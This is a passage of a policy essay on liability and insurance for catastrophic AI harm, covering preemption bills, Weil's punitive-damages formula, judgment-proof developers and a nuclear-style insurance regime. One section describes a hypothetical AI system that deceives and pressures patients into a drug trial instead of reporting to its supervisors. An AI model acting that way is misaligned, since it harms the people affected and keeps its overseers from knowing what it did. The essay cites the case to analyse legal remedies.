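The Court has also distinguished approving a product from declining to regulate it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. The Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards, but the Court still let her husband sue the engine's manufacturer for not fitting one. By the same reasoning, a developer could not easily escape a suit just because officials could have blocked its model and did not.

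### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text sets no end date for preemption, whereas an earlier draft would have limited it to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

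The bill would probably displace most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The clause forbids states to "enforce" laws that impose "new" obligations, which suggests that the drafters meant to include existing laws, though a state might argue that a law already in force does not impose "new" obligations. The final text should state explicitly whether existing laws are covered.

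Victims would keep their ordinary claims. The U.S. House bill preserves state laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, including negligence law. The hospital families could still sue, and the developer could not win simply by showing that it had passed a federal review. A claim that the company should have warned hospitals about its test results would be less secure, because it resembles the state disclosure rules that the bill bans. The ARCH Act targets AI developers, so the exception for general laws would not cover it. But a state could probably still adopt it, because it makes developers pay for harm and does not require disclosures, audits or reports.

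State attorneys general could no longer seek their states' AI penalties but could enforce the federal ones. The federal maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that broke its published framework for 300 days could owe $300 million.

A state could not sue over violations that the U.S. Attorney General was already pursuing against the same company, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. If the federal case ended in a binding judgment or settlement for a small sum, the state could not resume its own. An administration on good terms with a developer could protect it this way. The danger would be smaller if a judge decided whether the federal government was pursuing its case diligently, as courts already do under the Clean Water Act.

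The bill would also protect developers by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could go to court against any other restriction imposed for that reason.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* opposes the bill's preemption of state safeguards and points out that whistleblowers would have no channel to report violations. The Institute for Law & AI considered the bill's predecessor the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but wanted Congress to reject it as written and pass a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

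### The Senate draft, Anthropic's bill and Cantwell's framework

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. It would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reports. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

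The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. If "AI laws" meant only statutes about AI, the hospital families could still sue for negligence, and the new federal duty might help them show what a careful developer should do. If the clause covered every state "requirement", a court could follow *Riegel* and dismiss their case. The families would then have no one to sue if only the secretary could enforce the federal duty. A sentence preserving ordinary tort claims would prevent this.

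Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. Stanciuc reports that the company called its wording on this point "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require outside evaluators to be licensed, and the government would have to persuade a court before blocking a model. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 does not necessarily conflict with this draft, since a company can want one national set of safety rules and still accept that victims may sue. Whether the draft would let victims sue depends on the revised wording.

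Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own framework in October. She is in line to lead the committee when her party takes control of the Senate, so her approach may now matter more than the draft Cruz was negotiating. The framework cannot displace state law until it is written into a bill, and cases such as *Riegel* show how much will depend on the exact wording.

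| Text | Status | State AI laws | Victims' ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In the House, with a revision under way | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Mostly preserved, except against licensed reviewers |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Overrides them | Depends on the wording |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Overrides some | Depends on the wording |

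### After the midterm elections

Democrats plan to propose independent testing of advanced AI and stronger consumer protections once they control both chambers of Congress in January. They may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes, which mentions no specific bill. Representative Trahan is already revising the FRONTIER Act. She released a summary of the new version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reports. Her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue over harm by AI agents, which suggests that she does not see national safety rules as a substitute for lawsuits.

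President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. But the two sides could compromise by giving developers one set of safety rules without blocking victims' negligence claims. In March, according to Biometric Update, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but to preserve states' general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction.

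### Can protection reward honesty without excusing carelessness?

The case for a single set of disclosure rules is strong, because a developer that must send similar reports to several states under different deadlines spends money without making its models safer. Uniformity is a much weaker reason to displace negligence claims, because the duty to take reasonable care is broadly similar across the country and companies in other industries manage the differences. A liability shield in one state would not create a national rule either. If the hospital attack crossed from Illinois into Indiana, SB 3444 might protect the developer from lawsuits by only some of the families.

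Supporters also want developers to know in advance what the law expects. A certificate could provide that certainty, but SB 3444 would provide only some of it, because families could still allege recklessness and a developer might spend years in court over what its executives knew. A list of required tests, enforced through ordinary negligence law, would give developers more guidance without excusing those that ignored other obvious dangers.

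From 1996, people in Michigan generally could not sue a manufacturer over a drug that federal officials had approved. The law made an exception for companies that had withheld or misrepresented information to get the approval. But a federal appeals court held in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004) that patients could not use the exception unless the federal government had itself found that the company committed fraud. Michigan repealed this protection in 2023. An AI law with a similar exception should let victims prove the deception themselves, and Congress would have to authorize this if the developer had lied to a federal agency.

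The best argument for protection is that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and writing them down. A law could remove that deterrent by barring victims from using a report as evidence if the developer had promptly sent it to officials. The developer in the earlier example would still expect to pay $250 million if it skipped the $200 million precaution, so it would have a reason to run the test and act on the result.

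This would deprive the hospital families of their best evidence. A narrower rule could protect the report but let the families question the engineers who ran the tests and examine the model themselves. The law could instead protect developers that disclose their results from punitive damages only, as some states already do for makers of approved drugs. The families could then use the report to recover their losses, and a developer that had hidden it would also risk punitive damages.

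## What if the damage is more than the company can pay?

A court can award more in damages than a company has the assets to pay. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof.

In the deterrence example, a release carries a 1 percent chance of $50 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution halves that chance. A developer that would pay in full saves $250 million in expected damages by taking the precaution. If the developer can lose at most $20 billion, the precaution cuts its expected loss from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the precaution costs, so the developer will not buy it. It would need $40 billion at stake to break even.

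Limited assets also make the developer indifferent to how bad a disaster gets. A precaution that cut the damage from $50 billion to $25 billion would save this developer nothing, because either sum would bankrupt it.

Trout mentions a small effect in the other direction, which the economist Randolph Beard identified. A company can't lose money in court that it has already spent on safety, so safety costs it slightly less than it appears to. In the example, this effect is worth only $1 million (0.5 percent of $200 million) because the disaster is so unlikely.

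Some disasters would cause more damage than any company could pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) uses the COVID-19 pandemic for comparison, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer with $20 billion could pay about 0.125 percent of that. In the most extreme disaster, no court would be left to collect damages. The threat of prison can deter an executive whose company has nothing left to lose, but it also depends on a court surviving to impose the sentence.

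### Damages for disasters that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for that risk before such a disaster happens, in cases where a smaller harm reveals it.

His main example is an AI system that a company uses to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, the system deceives and pressures patients into joining instead of reporting the shortage to its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The harm is modest, but the company could not have been sure that a system willing to do this would cause no greater harm.

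Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total harm from the system that courts can compensate. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the larger danger. If precautions that halved the risk of this injury would also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1. If the same precautions would cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harm.

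Suppose the system in the drug trial had a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, which is 100 expected deaths. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so N is $1 billion. Suppose also that the system did $25 million of harm to the patients it deceived and another $25 million to patients who received wrong doses because of ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

| | Deceived patients | Patients given wrong doses |
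|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $25 million | $25 million |
| Connection to the larger danger (EP) | 1 | 0.25 |
| EP divided by the average of 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Punitive damages | $800 million | $200 million |

The punitive damages add up to N, so the company pays for the whole risk it took. If it had corrected only the arithmetic, its compensatory damages would have halved, but it would still have paid the deceived patients the full $1 billion in punitive damages. To reduce the punitive damages, it would have had to make the disaster less likely or prevent every compensable injury.

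The formula can itself produce sums too large for a company to pay, which is the problem it is meant to solve. Weil told AXRP that a court might also count a one in a million chance of human extinction. If it counted only the eight billion people now alive, at the same $10 million each, that would add $80 billion to N. A developer with $20 billion could pay only a quarter of that. Weil accepts that some risks are too large even for this method, and he combines it with compulsory insurance.

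### Judges, juries and missing warnings

American law conflicts with the proposal. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. In the drug trial example, a deceived patient with a $1 million injury would receive $32 million in punitive damages. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Under Weil's formula, nearly all of the punitive award reflects harm that people outside the case could have suffered but did not.

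Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and doubts that it would survive. Weil concedes that courts probably won't adopt it on their own, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's recommendation for a similar change. But a state legislature could remove the malice requirement, and he thinks a statute would help with the constitutional problem because it would warn companies in advance. He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

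Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of killing a million people at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, N is either $1 billion or $10 million. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little as long as the errors are not biased in one direction. He would have specialists test what a model can do and how likely it is to do it, then add up the expected harm from each way it could cause a disaster.

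This reply is weaker when a developer has limited assets. Suppose juries are right on average but award $40 billion half the time and nothing the other half. A developer with only $20 billion would pay $10 billion on average, half of what it should. Trout adds that unpredictable penalties may lead companies to invest in lawyers instead of safety. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving juries less freedom by using a fixed formula based on a checklist of warning signs. Weil finds that formula arbitrary and expects people to argue about whether each sign was present.

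The most serious objection is that there may be no smaller case before the disaster. A capable system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, or a criminal's first use of a model might be the catastrophic one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that his remedy would not work for such risks. He told AXRP that companies need only expect smaller cases, and that if the incentive is good enough, no company might ever have to pay. But that expectation has to be realistic, and he accepts that governments will need other tools for dangers that give no warning.

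Companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making a disaster less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected to the larger risk. That helps only if somebody can measure the connection, which is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

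### Charging for the risk in advance

Insurance could make a developer pay for the risk of a disaster in advance, through premiums. A company that expects bankruptcy to protect it has no reason to buy cover voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.

Suppose the developer with $20 billion must also carry $20 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. The precaution cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million. It also cuts the developer's expected losses from its own assets by $100 million, so the total saving is $200 million, which equals the cost of the precaution. If the developer had to carry slightly more insurance, the precaution would save it more than it costs.

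Insurance encourages precaution only if the insurer checks what precautions each developer takes and sets its premium accordingly. If every developer pays the same premium, the precaution again saves only $100 million. In a smaller disaster that the policy covered completely, the developer would lose nothing, so it would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

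A premium can also influence a founder who sincerely believes the model is safe, because the founder must still pay the insurer's price. Weil suggests that a licensing agency could decide how much cover a model needs, based on the worst harm it might do, and then allow its release if the developer can buy that cover. In February 2026 he was still proposing insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, alongside strict liability and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026).

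Insurers have sometimes made dangerous activities safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that was causing fires. In medicine, researchers used insurers' records of claims against anaesthetists to work out safer procedures, which reduced deaths and premiums.

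Insurers have also failed, some by charging too little to win customers and others by encouraging companies to fill in checklists or hide information instead of reducing risk. Safety research is expensive, and a rival insurer can use the results for free. Trout concludes in his December 2025 paper on insurance that insurers can do the most good with rare, large accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers.

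He recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A single insurer could not lose business to a cheaper rival and would keep the benefit of its own research. He would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk. But if established developers controlled the only insurer, they could keep out a newcomer by refusing to cover it, so the law would need to let newcomers appeal a refusal.

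Trout and colleagues expect insurers to struggle to control or price criminal misuse of AI, as they have with ordinary hacking. An insurer could check whether the developer in the hospital case verified its users' identities, but it could not predict when someone would attack a hospital.

Weil and Arnold make the more basic point that insurance premiums track risk only if the developer is liable for the harm. If Illinois had passed SB 3444, an insurer could have charged very little to cover disasters for which the developer would owe nothing. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability may instead make insuring against injury so much more expensive that the people it protects end up worse off, unless the improvement in safety is worth the extra cost. His warning is most convincing for harm to a developer's own customers, who would pay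 for the insurance through higher prices, and less so for harm to the hospital patients, who never bought the model.

### The $20 billion test

Trout (2025) examines whether AI developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim. He chose that figure because it seems to be about the most insurance any company can get. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars, and a company with several policies might have total coverage in the low tens of billions.

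Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass easily, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably fail. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge, because investors might provide the money or might pull out. This is partly why Trout no longer sees limited assets as the main obstacle. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

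The test shows that insurance could add little to what the richest companies already have at stake. It does not show that those companies could pay for a catastrophe, because $20 billion is the most insurers can offer, not an estimate of the harm. The disaster in the worked example causes $50 billion in damage.

### Insurers began to exclude AI

In 2025 most insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered some AI accidents by default. Insurers then began to write exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote an exclusion for generative AI that they have been able to add to general business liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. Trout and colleagues reported in July 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such exclusions.

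A few insurers now sell cover for AI failures, such as false statements and leaked data. These policies pay at most $50 million, compared with the $50 billion in the worked example and the $900 million that the hospital attack cost, not counting the sixty deaths. Older policies would also help little in a catastrophe, because they almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An insurer could cite the infrastructure exclusion after an attack on a region's hospitals.

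Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business AI systems, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims on the same day. AI also changes too quickly for past losses to be a reliable guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues, who include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, believe individual businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on safety standards. They think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but would need government help for anything larger.

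### How America insures nuclear reactors

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from enormous claims, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957. In 2024, Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

Each operator must buy private insurance for harm to the public. The current limit is $500 million per site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurers that provides it. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country must contribute, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the figures:

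| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Up to $158.0 million from each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Total | $15.5 billion |
| Total with a possible 5 percent surcharge on the reactors' contributions | About $16.3 billion |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the insurance pool for nuclear accidents at more than $16 billion. After an accident, operators owe no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

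The law caps liability at the total. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims fully if damage exceeds that cap, but has not set aside any money to do so. No American accident has come close to the cap. Insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, and reactor operators have never had to contribute to the shared fund.

The Act also concentrates liability on the operator. Victims can sue the company that built a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays, so suppliers do not need to insure against the same accident separately. If the regulator declares an accident extraordinary, the operator can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful. The regulator made no such declaration after Three Mile Island.

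Every operator might have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which one plant's managers ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body. The inspectors took their concerns to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

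### A nuclear regime for AI

Trout would adapt this system to frontier developers. A developer would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable for it, the developer's liability would be capped, and insurance would be compulsory. A legislature could define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved or the people and infrastructure affected.

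The phrase "easily could have" matters because it would let courts learn from accidents that do little damage. The hospital attack could qualify even if technicians had restored the computers before anyone died, although the developer would then owe damages only for the disruption.

Commercial insurers could not cover a $50 billion disaster, so an AI version would also need something like the reactors' shared fund. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever damage one of them cannot pay. In the worked example, the developer would lose its $20 billion and its rivals would owe the other $30 billion. The precaution would then cut the rivals' expected losses from $300 million to $150 million, so they would gain even if they gave the developer $120 million towards its cost. The developer would gain too, because it would pay the remaining $80 million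 and save $100 million.

That bargain would be harder to strike among AI developers. Nuclear operators use similar reactors and rarely take each other's customers, whereas AI developers keep their methods secret and compete fiercely. There are also few AI developers to share the bill. If four rivals split $30 billion, each would owe $7.5 billion just when the disaster had frightened its own customers and investors. A careful developer might also reasonably object to covering damage caused by a reckless one. The law could partly answer this objection by letting an independent inspector see every member's safety tests and raise careless members' contributions.

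### Is a liability cap a subsidy?

EBSCO reports that critics of Price-Anderson call it a subsidy to the nuclear industry. The same criticism would apply to a liability cap for AI. If a release carries a 1 percent chance of $50 billion of harm and the law caps liability at $20 billion, the public bears $300 million of expected harm for which the developer pays nothing.

Trout defends a cap on liability by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A cap well above the company's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore put more money at stake than unlimited liability does. He also argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would mostly make companies do less AI work rather than take more care.

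This is a good argument for capping a startup's liability but a poor one for capping Alphabet's. A $20 billion cap would protect most of Alphabet's wealth from victims who could otherwise collect it, and even a $200 billion cap might protect some. A cap that rose with a company's net assets would avoid giving the richest developers the largest benefit.

Trout and colleagues point out that the nuclear system has earned the government a modest net profit. This doesn't show that the industry pays a fair price for the government's guarantee, because a guarantee against a rare disaster will usually look profitable until the disaster happens. The government based its nuclear fees on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator that improved its safety did not pay less.

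To avoid this mistake with AI, Trout's paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the government cover the largest disasters and charge developers a risk-based fee for each training run. If the precaution cut the fee from $300 million to $150 million, the developer would save $250 million in total, including the $100 million saving from its own assets, which would make the precaution worth buying.

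The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. It would pay people more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy when most others are honest. A developer's own answers would not affect its own fee. The method could discourage lying, but it would not correct a mistake that most experts shared, and Trout acknowledges it needs more testing. Some of the fee revenue would support safety research.

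### Who would pay the rest?

A company's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although it had reportedly lost about $5 billion the year before on revenue of $3.7 billion. By that autumn they valued it at about $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. Much of that value lies in software, reputation and expected growth, which a catastrophe could destroy. Key employees could leave, since California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a rival. In bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a data centre's chips, would normally take it before victims received anything.

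The table assumes a developer that had $20 billion of insurance, far more than it could buy for AI today, and could still raise $20 billion after the disaster. Each death counts as $10 million, though courts usually award less.

| Disaster | Loss | The developer and its insurers pay | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital attack ($900 million plus sixty deaths) | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
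| The worked example | $50 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| A million deaths | $10 trillion | $40 billion | $9.96 trillion |
| A pandemic as costly to the United States as COVID-19 | $16 trillion | $40 billion | $15.96 trillion |

The leading developers could probably pay the damages from the hospital attack, if the families could prove their case. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue could not, even though its model might be just as dangerous. For the disasters in the last two rows, adding Alphabet's entire net worth would barely reduce the shortfall.

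Victims and their health, life and property insurers would bear the unpaid losses first. Taxpayers would probably come next, because a government can hardly refuse to help after a national disaster. A developer that expects this has even less reason to be careful.

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already had. It also created a fund that paid about $7 billion of public money to the injured and the families of the dead. The airlines had paid nothing in advance for the limit or the fund.
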